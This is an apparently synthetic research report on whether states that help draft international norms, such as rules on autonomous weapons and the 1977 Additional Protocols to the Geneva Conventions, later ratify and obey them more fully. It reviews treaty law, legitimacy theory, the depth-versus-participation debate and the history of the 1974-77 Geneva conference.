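# Inclusive drafting and the later uptake of international norms for military AI

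## What do "inclusive drafting", "uptake" and "stringency" mean?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch battlefields, pick out targets and guide weapons. Governments have discussed international limits on some of these uses since 2014. They disagree about what the rules should forbid and who should write them. A small group of states that already agree with each other can write a text and invite others to join later, or states can draft it in a conference open to every affected state. Defenders of open drafting often argue that states follow rules they helped to write.

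That disagreement arose again in November 2026, at a meeting of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Most of the governments that took part wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the parties could not agree to negotiate them. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 supporting states at the midpoint of the meeting (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST, a legal news service, describes the same 98 more loosely, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The CCW works by consensus, so a text passes only if no party formally objects, and the United States and Russia opposed a treaty mandate. The parties instead gave a group of experts two years to work on an "instrument"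 and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

Whether this process was inclusive depends on how the word is defined. Every party could attend, speak and block, but the majority could not obtain the text it wanted.

### The law, the states and the weapons

International humanitarian law limits how states and armed groups fight wars, and protects people who are not fighting. Its core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which cover wounded soldiers on land, wounded and shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war, and civilians in enemy hands. Only about sixty states negotiated the Conventions, at a time when much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule, but every state has since joined them. The 1949 texts deal mainly with people in enemy hands and contain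 little on how an army may choose its targets. A Geneva conference held between 1974 and 1977 added many of the missing rules in two Additional Protocols, the first for international wars and the second for internal ones. Debates about military AI rely heavily on Protocol I, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

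Many states at that conference belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of countries that declined to join either Cold War alliance. It grew out of an Asian-African conference at Bandung in 1955, and leaders such as Tito of Yugoslavia, Nehru of India and Nasser of Egypt brought 25 states together for its first summit, in Belgrade in 1961. The movement now has about 120 members, including nearly all of Africa and much of Asia, the Middle East, Latin America and the Caribbean. Brazil, Mexico and China are only observers, so "non-aligned" does not mean the same as "Global South". Writers in the 1970s usually said "Third World" for much the same group of states. The movement has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and its joint statements do not bind its members, whose interests differ. India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons, while many others import almost all their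 arms. The rivals Iran and Saudi Arabia are both members. On autonomous weapons, Pakistan has long pressed for a treaty and India has resisted one. A joint paper from the movement is therefore weak evidence of what any single member will do, and uptake has to be counted state by state.

International norms for military AI address roughly two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Targeting support software sorts surveillance data or proposes targets, and a person approves the strike. The CCW talks cover only autonomous weapons, while REAIM, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain held since 2023, covers both. The distinction is less clear in combat, because a person who approves each suggestion in a few seconds may add little judgment. Project Ploughshares reports in *The Machines Aren't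 Waiting* that both sides in the war in Ukraine have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack.

### How states make a norm

A negotiation normally starts from a mandate, a decision by a body of states that sets the subject, the timetable and often the legal form of the result. Agreeing on a mandate can take years. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in March, in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, that the CCW's parties were still considering a non-binding text that might lead to negotiations later. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that in October the Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee proposed a mandate of fifteen negotiating days a year in 2027 and 2028.

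The chair, a group of governments or an outside body such as the ICRC then writes a first draft. Delegations propose amendments, and disputed words usually stay in square brackets until one side gives way. The text can change a great deal at this stage. In the November dispute, "consider and formulate" was first proposed as an alternative to "negotiate", which was finally replaced by "elaborate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account sympathetic to a treaty.

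Adoption settles the text. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules. An international conference adopts a treaty's text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. International law therefore does not require consensus, but states can choose it for a particular forum.

Adopting a treaty's text does not bind any state. A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification only promises not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It consents to be bound by ratifying, usually after its parliament has approved the text. A state that was absent from the negotiation, or did not exist at the time, can often join by accession, which has the same legal effect. The treaty enters into force once enough states have joined. From then on, each party must perform it in good faith and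 cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. States that have not joined have no obligations under the treaty, but one of its rules can bind them if it becomes customary law, a practice that states generally accept as legally required.

A state may also join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of some provision for itself. The Vienna Convention bars reservations that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and a treaty can prohibit reservations altogether. If one state reserves its position on an article, the other party may rely on the same exemption towards it. Another state may object to a reservation, but if it stays silent for twelve months it is normally considered to have accepted it.

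After joining a treaty, a state has to put its rules into national law, military manuals and training, because they will not affect an attack if no officer has heard of them. The state may later leave on the terms set by the treaty or the Vienna Convention. For example, Swissinfo notes that several countries have withdrawn from the convention banning anti-personnel mines.

A voluntary declaration avoids most of this. Governments agree on a text, or one government writes it, and others endorse it. No ratification follows, so no parliament need vote, and a state that changes its mind can stop acting on the text. Unlike breaking a treaty, this is not unlawful and brings at most political embarrassment. Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the parties intended to create legal duties, not on its title. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose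 the word "declaration" to show that they do not mean to bind themselves, yet the 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong was a treaty. Some non-binding texts have also gained legal force over time, and provisions of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights are the usual example.

### Four parts of inclusion

Inclusive drafting, in the full sense, means that all affected states can attend, propose text and influence the decision. It has four parts, and a process can do well on one and badly on the others.

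Attendance is the easiest to measure, from invitations and lists of participants, but the two do not always match. Just Security reports that the organisers of the REAIM summits invited every state except Russia, although not every state came. Counting invitations rather than delegations would therefore make those summits look close to universal.

Money and expertise limit what a state can do in a negotiation. Useful measures are the size of its delegation, the number of lawyers, officers and engineers in it, the working papers it files, and whether a fund paid for its travel. Much of the work also happens outside the formal sessions. Løvold describes the chairs' consultations on the October 2026 draft mandate as informal, closed and held with missions based in Geneva. This favours governments that keep disarmament specialists in the city. A foreign ministry with one arms-control official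 also cannot follow every forum where AI is discussed. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) found AI on the agendas of bodies both inside and outside the United Nations during 2025.

Control of the text is harder to observe. One method is to trace the adopted articles back through the amendments to the first draft and note whose proposals survived. The share of a state's proposals that reach the final text gives only a rough score, because it counts a change to a comma the same as a prohibition, and because governments often do not propose what they expect to be rejected. Who wrote the first draft deserves separate attention, since later speakers must argue against existing wording.

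The decision rule determines how many states can stop a text. Under consensus, one state can. Under the two-thirds rule, with all 128 CCW parties present and voting, 86 votes would adopt a text and 43 would block it. If the 98 states in the campaign's count were all parties and all voted for a treaty mandate, they would have carried it with 12 votes to spare. That assumption is generous, because some were merely open to the idea and governments vote more cautiously when a vote has consequences. Consensus lets a small state block a text but gives it no power to pass one. Majority voting allows a large coalition of small states to pass a text over the objections of the strongest states. The rule can also affect negotiations without a vote, since delegates who know that one is available may compromise.

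### Measuring uptake

Uptake is what states do with a finished norm. The stages below run roughly from least to most demanding, although a state can skip some of them.

| Stage | What to count | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement or signature | How many states, and how soon | Either costs a government little |
| Ratification or accession | Share of states that have joined after five, ten or twenty years | A slow parliament looks like a reluctant government |
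| Reservations | How many, and which articles they touch | Some states label a reservation a "declaration" |
| National law | Statutes, military manuals, procedures for reviewing new weapons | A manual may have no effect on training |
| Obedience | Conduct in war, from investigations, court judgments and field reports | A state at peace has few chances to break the rules |
| Staying in | Notices of withdrawal | A state can ignore a treaty without leaving it |

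Anyone counting reservations has to read each statement, because its label can mislead. An interpretative declaration is supposed only to clarify a state's position, but the legal definition of a reservation covers any statement that purports to exclude or modify a treaty's effect, "however phrased or named".

Totals alone are weak evidence about the effects of drafting. It is more useful to compare states that took part with otherwise similar states that did not. A fair comparison is difficult because a government that sends a large delegation probably already cared about the subject and might have ratified early anyway. States that became independent after a conference closed help somewhat, because they were absent due to timing rather than lack of interest.

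### Measuring stringency

Stringency is how much a norm demands, which depends on its scope, precision, exceptions and checking. Scope is which weapons, wars and actors the norm covers. A norm is precise if two competent lawyers, given the same facts, would reach the same answer. A phrase like "meaningful human control" leaves them plenty of room to differ. Exceptions include open carve-outs and small qualifiers such as "where feasible", which can excuse much of what the main clause forbids. Checking includes reports, inspections, inquiries and courts.

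A researcher can have two people score each of these separately on a short scale and check how often they agree. Adding the scores into one total is risky because a precise ban on a weapon nobody wants may score well and change nothing, so each clause should also be compared with the law that already applied. In the November talks, by Løvold's account, one version of the mandate would have had the new instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Such an instrument could win very wide acceptance and require almost nothing new of anyone.

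### Legitimacy, self-interest and the claim under test

Here, a rule has legitimacy when a state believes it should be obeyed because of how it was made and who made it. States also accept rules out of self-interest or because of outside pressure. A country with no autonomous weapons gives up little by banning them and may restrain a better-armed neighbour. A government may join because an ally or a donor presses it to. The ratification record is the same in all of these cases.

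A state with influence over the drafting tends to get a text that suits it, so if it then ratifies, self-interest may be the whole explanation. The evidence for legitimacy is stronger when a state accepts a rule that disadvantages it, or ratifies a text after losing the argument over an important article. Official speeches are weaker evidence, since a government that dislikes a rule's content has good reason to complain about the procedure.

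This report tests the claim that a state with a real part in drafting a norm takes it up more fully than a similar state without one, partly because it took part. Critics reply that any gain in uptake comes from weaker rules. The claim would be weakened if states that joined later and had no part in drafting ratified as quickly and complied as well as the drafters. It would also be weakened if the drafters attached more reservations than latecomers did, or ratified and then fought as before. The critics would have to explain any case in which broad participation produced a stricter text than the great powers wanted and states still joined and obeyed it.

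## Why might taking part make states accept a rule, and why might it weaken the rule?

States that help to write a rule may accept it more readily for at least four reasons, and each would leave different evidence. The simplest is self-interest, since a government in the room can trade its support for wording that suits it. If self-interest explains everything, attendance matters only if it changes the text. A state that stayed at home but likes the result should then ratify as quickly as one that sent thirty delegates, and a state that attended but lost every argument should be no more willing to ratify than one that stayed away.

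Fair procedure may also create a sense of obligation that does not depend on a rule's content. The international lawyer Thomas Franck made the best-known case for this. In *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), he observed that most states follow international rules much of the time, sometimes against their short-term interest, although hardly anyone enforces them. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, he explained this partly through legitimacy, which he traced to "right process" in how officials make and apply a rule. He drew on Tom Tyler's research in American communities, which suggests that people who accept an authority's right to decide will obey it whether or not they risk punishment.

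Franck argues that four features make a rule more legitimate. Determinacy is clarity about what the rule requires. Symbolic validation is the ceremony and pedigree that mark a rule as authoritative. Coherence means that the rule treats like cases alike, and adherence means that it was made under accepted rules about how to make rules. If Franck is right, even states that lost an argument at the conference should join and obey.

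Franck's theory supports inclusive drafting less firmly than its advocates might hope. Consent is one of the ground rules of the system he describes, but a state can consent by acceding to a text it never saw in draft. Clarity may also suffer when many governments have to agree, though it does not always. Franck's example is the continental shelf, the seabed off a coast that the coastal state may exploit. A 1958 convention set its limit at a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that as far as anyone could extract the resources, so the limit moved with technology. The parties had used this formula to cover their differences, and Franck points out that a vague standard makes a breach easier to justify. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea replaced the formula with measured distances and depths, even though about 160 states took part in negotiating it, compared with 86 at the 1958 conference.

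In another of his cases, legitimacy shaped a government's arguments but not its final conduct. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction except for domestic matters, and had reserved the right to decide what counted as domestic. American lawyers considered using this absolute defence but did not, presumably because few people would have believed that a war in Central America was a domestic affair. But after the court ruled in November 1984 that it could hear the case, the United States declared the dispute inherently political and stopped taking part.

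Delegates may also help a rule take hold after they return home. An army lawyer who has spent months arguing over what precautions an attacker must take knows what the words mean and which objections the conference answered, and probably feels some pride in having helped write the rule. That lawyer may later draft the military manual and brief the parliamentary committee. If delegates do have this influence, it should be stronger where a state sent officers and lawyers than where one ambassador covered the talks, and it should fade as the delegates retire or fall from favour. It should also affect manuals and training more than the date of ratification.

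Amitav Acharya, a political scientist who works on Asian regional politics, argues that participation matters most after a rule is drafted. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004) he compared how two imported ideas fared in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Governments there accepted cooperative security, the idea that rivals should discuss their security together, after local officials and scholars had reworked it to fit ASEAN's habit of informal consultation. Acharya calls this reworking localisation. The same governments resisted humanitarian intervention, which clashed with their rule against interfering in one another's affairs. On his account, a state can accept a rule it had no part in drafting if people in its region have adapted it. Uptake should then cluster by region, and the adapted version may be looser than the original.

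### Tests of fair procedure

Of these routes, researchers have tested fair procedure most directly. The results are encouraging for small groups and much less so for large conferences. Druckman and Wagner's review describes an experiment by Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler in which people played attorneys for homeowners and contractors. The pairs reached better agreements when they regarded the process as fair. The review also reports that historical negotiations between governments led to better agreements when national representatives followed principles of fair procedure.

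Historical studies of this kind depend on judgment. Wagner and Druckman (2010) scored past negotiations for four types of procedural justice, including transparency and fair representation, and also measured how the negotiators behaved and what they agreed. Two people who independently classified statements as problem solving or bargaining matched on 73% of them, and on 91% when classifying the articles of the final agreements. A finding based on such scores can hold up despite some disagreement between readers, but a weak effect could easily be missed.

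The best available test is *Bargaining over Weapons*, by Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman, which examined ten bilateral and ten multilateral arms control negotiations. Fair procedure strongly affected how effective the bilateral talks were, though half of those cases accounted for most of the effect. The study found no such effect in the multilateral talks, which are the setting that matters for a rule open to every state. Ten cases are too few to rule out a modest influence, however. One possible reason for the difference is that two governments can each walk out if they feel cheated, so respect for the other side is close to a condition of any deal. When a hundred delegations take part, giving most of them a fair hearing may not persuade the two or three whose agreement is hardest to get.

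Effectiveness is also different from uptake. *Negotiating effectively*, Albin and Druckman's parallel study of environmental talks, defined effectiveness by how far the parties agreed, how long they took and how comprehensive the agreement was. All three are settled by the end of a conference, before any parliament votes on a rule or any army has to follow it.

Albin and Druckman studied sixteen civil wars from 1990 to 1995 to see whether justice in the talks and in the terms went with a stable agreement, as Druckman recalls in *Justice Turning Points and Bridging Research and Practice*. Druckman and Wagner's review singles out equality in the terms as the feature that went with more durable peace. Because this finding concerns the content of agreements, it fits the self-interest route at least as well as Franck's.

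In a survey experiment, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, gave respondents in four countries different descriptions of international bodies. Both procedure and results affected how legitimate respondents thought the bodies were, though fewer institutional qualities mattered for security bodies than for economic ones. A fair process may therefore help a government persuade its voters to support a treaty. But defence ministries may not think like survey respondents, and Albin warns against simply assuming that findings from social psychology hold for negotiations among states.

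### High compliance with shallow treaties

A treaty drafted at an open conference may be worth little even if nearly every state joins and obeys it. In the early 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and several other scholars, whom critics called the managerial school, argued that states generally comply with treaties without any threat of punishment. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous texts, lack of money or expertise, and events outside a government's control, and recommended clearer rules, technical help and more openness.

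Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but explained it differently. They imagined a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%, then counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district and in a better-funded one. She finds equally few in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

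Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Even a strict ban is shallow if it covers a weapon that states don't want.

They use a simple model of trade to argue that deeper agreements need stronger punishment. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. The larger the cut, the more each gains by secretly keeping its own tariff high while the other lowers its tariff, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5% cut holds if cheating would bring two rounds of retaliation. If each side threatens to retaliate for ever, the deepest cut the two can sustain is about 37%, and a deeper one would collapse however fairly they negotiated it.

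Arms control offers some support for the view of Downs and colleagues that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at roughly the existing number. The second, in 1979, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set real limits on warships, and cheating was widespread. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for instance, exceeded its announced size by 20%. Some later agreements do not fit the pattern. The strategic arms reduction treaty of 1991 cut warheads by about 40% with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so nobody can say what it would have done without the treaty. That is a fair point about the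 baseline, but it also sets aside the contrary cases with the deepest cuts.

The strongest example against inclusive drafting in Downs and colleagues is the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against pollution. Its negotiators reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution went on rising. Anyone who counted only signatures would have called the plan a success. Rules for oil tankers, by contrast, became effective. Tankers had exceeded international limits on discharging oil for more than two decades, at times releasing up to thirty times the legal amount. A new convention in 1978 instead required them to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain ships without the right certificate at a cost of some $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues attribute the change to equipment that inspectors could see and a penalty that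 owners feared, and their explanation does not depend on who drafted the rule.

### Starting small and admitting others later

If reluctant members make a treaty shallow, one answer is to leave them out at the start. Downs and colleagues suggested this in 1996 and developed the idea in a second article in 1998. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the reasoning with eleven states ranked by how much pollution each wants the rule to allow, from least to most. Members choose one limit for all by simple majority, so the middle state's preference wins. That is state six if all eleven join, but state three if only the five greenest states form a club, which makes the limit much tighter. The 1998 article assumed a two-thirds vote, which does not alter the argument. The club then admits others as they become willing to live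 with its rule.

Starting with a small group and letting other states join later is close to like-minded drafting. It conflicts with the ownership argument at one point, because latecomers have to accept a text that others wrote. If a share in the drafting matters greatly, their uptake should lag behind the founders'. If it matters little, starting small barely reduces uptake and adds a good deal of depth. In 1996, Downs and colleagues wrote "We do not know" on the question of whether states must choose between a strict rule and a wide community.

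### When members can take on different duties

Gilligan attributes the trade-off to the assumption that every member must accept the same limit, and he built a model without that assumption. In the model, a randomly chosen state proposes a treaty, naming the states it invites and a separate limit for each. If any invited state refuses, bargaining goes to another round with a new proposer. Once all accept, members who cheat face retaliation for a set period.

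He worked through a case with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit one unit of pollution and the fifth would emit two, a total of six. With all five in the treaty, the total falls to 2.18. If the four cleaner states exclude the fifth, the total is 3.47, and three of the four cut their own pollution by less than they would with all five in. They cut more in the larger group because even a small concession from the dirtiest state gives them something in return. None of them has to relax its own limit to bring the fifth state in, since that state wants to keep polluting and gains nothing if its neighbours pollute too.

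The fifth state would be better off outside, benefiting from everyone else's restraint without limiting itself. Gilligan prevents this by assuming that nothing takes effect unless every invited state agrees, so holding out only prolongs the talks. The model's weakness is that few real treaties work that way, so a holdout can usually wait until enough others have joined and then benefit. Gilligan also concedes that the trade-off returns when one rule has to fit every state.

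Castro (2013), in *Regime design and cooperation*, notes that many environmental agreements set different rules for different groups of countries, especially developing ones. The law of war does this far less. Both sides in a war have the same duties, and a government would find it hard to explain to its soldiers why the enemy may lawfully do what they may not. Among weapons treaties, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does allow five members to have nuclear weapons and forbid the rest, and India has refused to join because it considers the treaty discriminatory. Reservations offer some of Gilligan's flexibility, but other states may claim the same exemption.

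In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) compiled the largest data set on the question, covering 211 global environmental treaties and protocols open to all states. They recorded whether each text contained certain features and compared the number of ratifications by 2006, allowing for subject matter and how long each treaty had been open.

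| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Precise numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | no significant difference |
| Enforcement | no significant difference |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance available to all members | 79% more |
| Assistance aimed at developing countries | 648% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

Precise rules did put states off, as the critics expected, but checks on compliance apparently did not. Bernauer and colleagues concluded that negotiators need not always weaken a treaty to attract members. The figure for help to developing countries means about seven and a half times as many ratifications. This probably overstates the effect, because negotiators tend to include such help in treaties that they already hope every state will join.

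There are other reasons for caution. The monitoring provisions may have been too weak for any government to mind, and Bernauer and colleagues admit they cannot exclude this. The model also predicted 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which had 109. Above all, the data include only finished treaties. If states removed every hard clause in order to agree, the treaty appears in the data as one without hard clauses, and if the talks collapsed, it does not appear at all. The study can therefore show which texts attract members, but not who wrote them or what the drafters gave up to reach agreement.

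*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, raises the possibility that a body which starts without the trade-off may develop it as it gains members while still deciding by consensus, because each newcomer adds another possible veto. One remedy is to change how the body decides without changing its membership, as the trade system did for disputes. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could block the report of the panel that judged it, and members authorised sanctions only once. According to Downs and colleagues, the World Trade Organization instead adopts a panel's report unless every member agrees to reject it.

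### An invented example

An example with invented states and numbers illustrates the difference between attendance and the decision rule. Six small states each hold 5% of the world's stock of some weapon. On a strictness scale from 0 to 10, the strictest rules they would accept are 9, 8, 8, 7, 6 and 6. Two large states each hold 35% and would accept no more than 3 and 2. A treaty's score is its strictness multiplied by the share of the world's stock held by the states that join.

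The last column adds an assumed effect on outsiders: every state that stays out still restrains itself by one point, perhaps because allies, arms buyers or its own public now expect it to.

| Who drafts, and how they decide | Strictness | Weapons covered | Score | Score if outsiders move one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two large states alone | 2 | 70% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| All eight, each with a veto | 2 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
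| All eight, by two-thirds vote; six join | 6 | 30% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Three like-minded small states | 8 | 15% | 1.2 | 2.05 |

Inviting the small states while giving everyone a veto leaves the text unchanged, with strictness still at 2, and the score rises only because more states are bound. Keeping the same eight states but switching to the two-thirds rule triples the strictness and loses both large states. Attendance and the decision rule therefore affect different parts of the result, and a study that records only who attended would miss the effect of the decision rule.

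Which treaty scores highest depends heavily on how outsiders respond. If they ignore the rule, the consensus treaty does. The two-thirds treaty overtakes it once outsiders move by about 0.3 of a point, and the like-minded treaty does so at about 0.94. The majority could also compromise by voting for strictness 3, which would bring in one of the large states and cover 65% of the weapons, for a score of 1.95 before any effect on outsiders.

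The example can also be used to measure the effect of ownership. Suppose the two large states write their treaty alone and leave it open. All six small states would accept strictness 2, so they could join afterwards, and the score would reach 2.0, the same as with the conference of eight. If only interests matter, including the small states under consensus gains nothing over inviting them later. Inclusion makes a difference only if states that join later obey the rule less well than states that helped draft it. If the latecomers obeyed two-thirds as well, the score would be 1.8, and taking part in the drafting would have added 0.2.

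Gilligan's remedy, in which each state accepts its own limit, has the best score in theory, at 3.95. But the states with the most weapons would have the lightest duties, and a small state at war with one of them would have to fight under much tighter rules than its enemy. The six states seem very unlikely to agree to that.

All this assumes that the small states want strict rules. They may not when the subject is internal war, for instance, because a government may fear that any international rule will lend status to rebels or invite foreign interference. Suppose the small states' limits are instead 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, while the large states' limits stay at 3 and 2. Share of weapons is a poor measure for internal wars, but keeping it allows a comparison. If all eight states attend and each has a veto, they can agree only on strictness 1, for a score of 1.0. The two large states alone would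 have scored 1.4, so wider attendance has weakened the rule. Under the two-thirds rule, seven states would accept strictness 2 and the score would rise to 1.9, because the most reluctant government could no longer hold back the rest.

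## Who took part in drafting the 1977 Protocols, and who shaped the text?

Thirteen states met in Geneva in 1864 to write the first convention on wounded soldiers, and 64 met there in 1949 to write the four conventions still in force. Speakers gave both figures at the opening of the 1974-77 conference, according to the *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (1978), published by the Federal Political Department, the Swiss foreign ministry. The conference's president, the Swiss minister Pierre Graber, added that most of the states in 1949 had been European.

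In 1949, Western governments had enough votes to keep some subjects out, and they did so. Drawing on British, American, French and Red Cross archives, the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla found in *Social Pressure and the Making of Wartime Civilian Protection Rules* that a group led by the United States and Britain worked behind the scenes in 1949, and again in the 1950s, to block ICRC proposals for protecting civilians from attack. In 1965 the US State Department told its delegates at a Red Cross conference to oppose any resolution that would limit American freedom of action in Vietnam. By 1967, however, former colonies made up 45.5% of the United Nations' members, and a majority could form without Western consent.

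### The Tehran resolution and the expert meetings

That majority first used its votes on the laws of war at a UN human rights conference in Tehran in 1968. Seán MacBride, an Irish diplomat who headed the International Commission of Jurists, had encouraged Third World delegates to press for new law. India tabled the resolution with fifteen co-sponsors, including Egypt, Indonesia, Yugoslavia and Zambia as well as Denmark, Norway and Sweden. It passed by 67 votes to none, with South Vietnam and Switzerland abstaining. In December the General Assembly backed a follow-up by 95 to none.

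MacBride said later that the major powers disliked the Tehran resolution but could not risk opposing it. This is consistent with the files, in which US defence officials called the new proposals "an insidious threat" but thought that voting against them or abstaining would do the United States equal damage. The ICRC had been asking for new rules for years, and the U.S. Department of State's *Classified Report of the United States Delegation to the Diplomatic Conference* (1974) traces the project to a Red Cross resolution of 1965. The Tehran vote made the project much harder to ignore.

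The ICRC then called government experts to Geneva in 1971, but only 39 countries sent any, and some participants complained that developing countries were badly represented. The ICRC invited every party to the 1949 Conventions to a second meeting in 1972, and 77 governments sent more than 400 experts. ICRC staff, rather than governments, wrote the drafts at this stage. When British and American delegates complained that the drafts favoured other groups of states, the ICRC replied that it also had to keep good relations with the Third World.

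New states could influence the Protocols but not the Conventions themselves. Yves Sandoz, who attended the diplomatic conference as an ICRC lawyer, recalls in the ICRC's *The 1977 Additional Protocols to Geneva Conventions* (2017) that the planners chose separate protocols because they feared that renegotiating the 1949 Conventions in a tense political climate would weaken what those texts had achieved.

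About 125 states seem to have attended the first session in 1974, nearly twice as many as in 1949, though fewer were present on any one day. A roll-call on 28 February drew 108. Sources give different totals. Graber said at the opening that 117 states had accepted. The Organisation of African Unity's *Report on Diplomatic Conference on Humanitarian Law*, which its legal staff wrote two weeks after the session, gives 118, of which 29 were African. These lower figures probably describe the opening days, before latecomers arrived. The American delegation reported 125, but its annexed list has 126 names, 34 of them African states, counting South Africa. Mabitsela (2024), in *Effects for Representation of African National Liberation Movements in the United Nations*, also gives 126.

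### Who could sit in the room

The conference spent its first weeks arguing over further invitations. Mali's delegate argued that everyone affected by rules between states should take part in drafting them. Algeria's delegate said that such problems could no longer be left to "a charmed circle". Israel's delegate answered that only states could take on the duties of a treaty, so organisations that were not states had no standing to write one.

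The delegates had not yet adopted rules of procedure, so they first had to decide what majority an invitation needed. The United States, Italy and Monaco asked for two-thirds. A group of 26 countries asked for a simple majority and won by 64 votes to 28, with 14 abstentions.

Guinea-Bissau was the easiest case. It had declared independence from Portugal in 1973, and more than sixty governments had recognised it. Portugal objected that the new state had neither population nor capital, but the conference seated it without a vote. One of its representatives later chaired a plenary meeting.

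The national liberation movements were a harder case because they did not claim to be governments of existing states. On 1 March the conference agreed, again without a vote, to invite movements that the relevant regional organisation recognised. The fourteen invited were the Palestine Liberation Organization and thirteen African movements, including the African National Congress of South Africa. They could speak, join the main committees and circulate proposals, but only states could vote. The African Group had wanted more, and the Organisation of African Unity called the reason for withholding the vote specious. Britain refused to join the consensus because the movements were getting greater rights than they had at the United Nations. Sources disagree on how many attended. Mabitsela says all fourteen did, while the American list of participants includes ten.

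The Provisional Revolutionary Government, the communist-led rival to the American-backed government in Saigon, asked for a full seat as a party to the Geneva Conventions. Its request failed by 38 votes to 37, with 33 abstentions. The American delegation had brought in a political officer from the Paris embassy to lobby, pressed governments in their capitals, and made sure friendly delegations attended. North Vietnam, an ally of the Provisional Revolutionary Government, had walked out in protest the day before. If it had stayed and San Marino, which voted against, had been absent, the request would have passed by 38 to 37.

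American delegates had deliberately separated the Vietnamese case from the others. They let the liberation movements in without a vote, stating only their reservations, in the hope that African and Arab governments would then feel less need to support the Vietnamese. By their own account, this worked. The Organisation of African Unity reported that most of the 33 abstentions were African, but the roll-call in the Federal Political Department's records shows only ten, including South Africa's. Fourteen African states voted for the invitation and Liberia voted against. Nine other African states on the American attendance list cast no vote. African governments had been united over colonial wars in Africa but split over Vietnam, and that split was enough for the United States to win the vote.

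All this took time. Committees had about two weeks of the nearly six-week session for their own work, and the plenary adopted no articles.

### Sharing out the offices, and the blocking third

The Swiss hosts had prepared a list of officers, expecting little trouble. Delegations rejected it and insisted on UN practice, under which regional groups divide the posts among themselves. After long consultations, the groups reached agreement on 1 March. Professor Sultan of Egypt became chairman of Committee III, which dealt with the protection of civilians. Its rapporteur, the officer who writes up a committee's work, was Richard Baxter, a Harvard law professor on the American delegation. Mantilla suggests that the Swiss probably assigned Baxter the post, but the American delegation's report describes a bargain among regional groups. On that account, the system that secured offices for Africa and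 Asia also gave the United States the post it would use most.

Britain and the United States had been worried about the voting rule since 1973. They expected to lose under a simple majority, so they wanted a two-thirds majority to be required for adopting articles in plenary. A British official estimated that about 40 states would make up a "blocking third". That fits the expected turnout, since blocking a text would take 40 votes if 117 states voted and 43 if 126 did. The Swiss had already planned to propose the two-thirds rule, and the conference adopted it.

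In the first session the Western states did not have 40 reliable votes. Only 28 states had opposed a simple majority for invitations, and 21 opposed a committee's decision to apply Protocol I to wars of national liberation. They came closest with the 38 votes against the Provisional Revolutionary Government, which the United States had collected one by one on a question that split the other side. The American delegation estimated that the developing countries and the Soviet bloc together had more than two-thirds of the votes. On civilian protection, the Western states both tried to divide this majority and moved the bargaining to a place where numbers counted for less.

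### The debate over protecting civilians

Committee III's open debate in 1974 showed how far apart the two sides were. The ICRC's draft banned attacks on civilians and required attackers to check their targets. It also contained the principle of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Syria rejected any weighing of the two. Hungary argued that civilian lives and military advantage could not be compared, and Ghana wanted the principle deleted because commanders could abuse it. The United States and its allies considered the principle essential, since almost any large attack on a defended town will kill some civilians.

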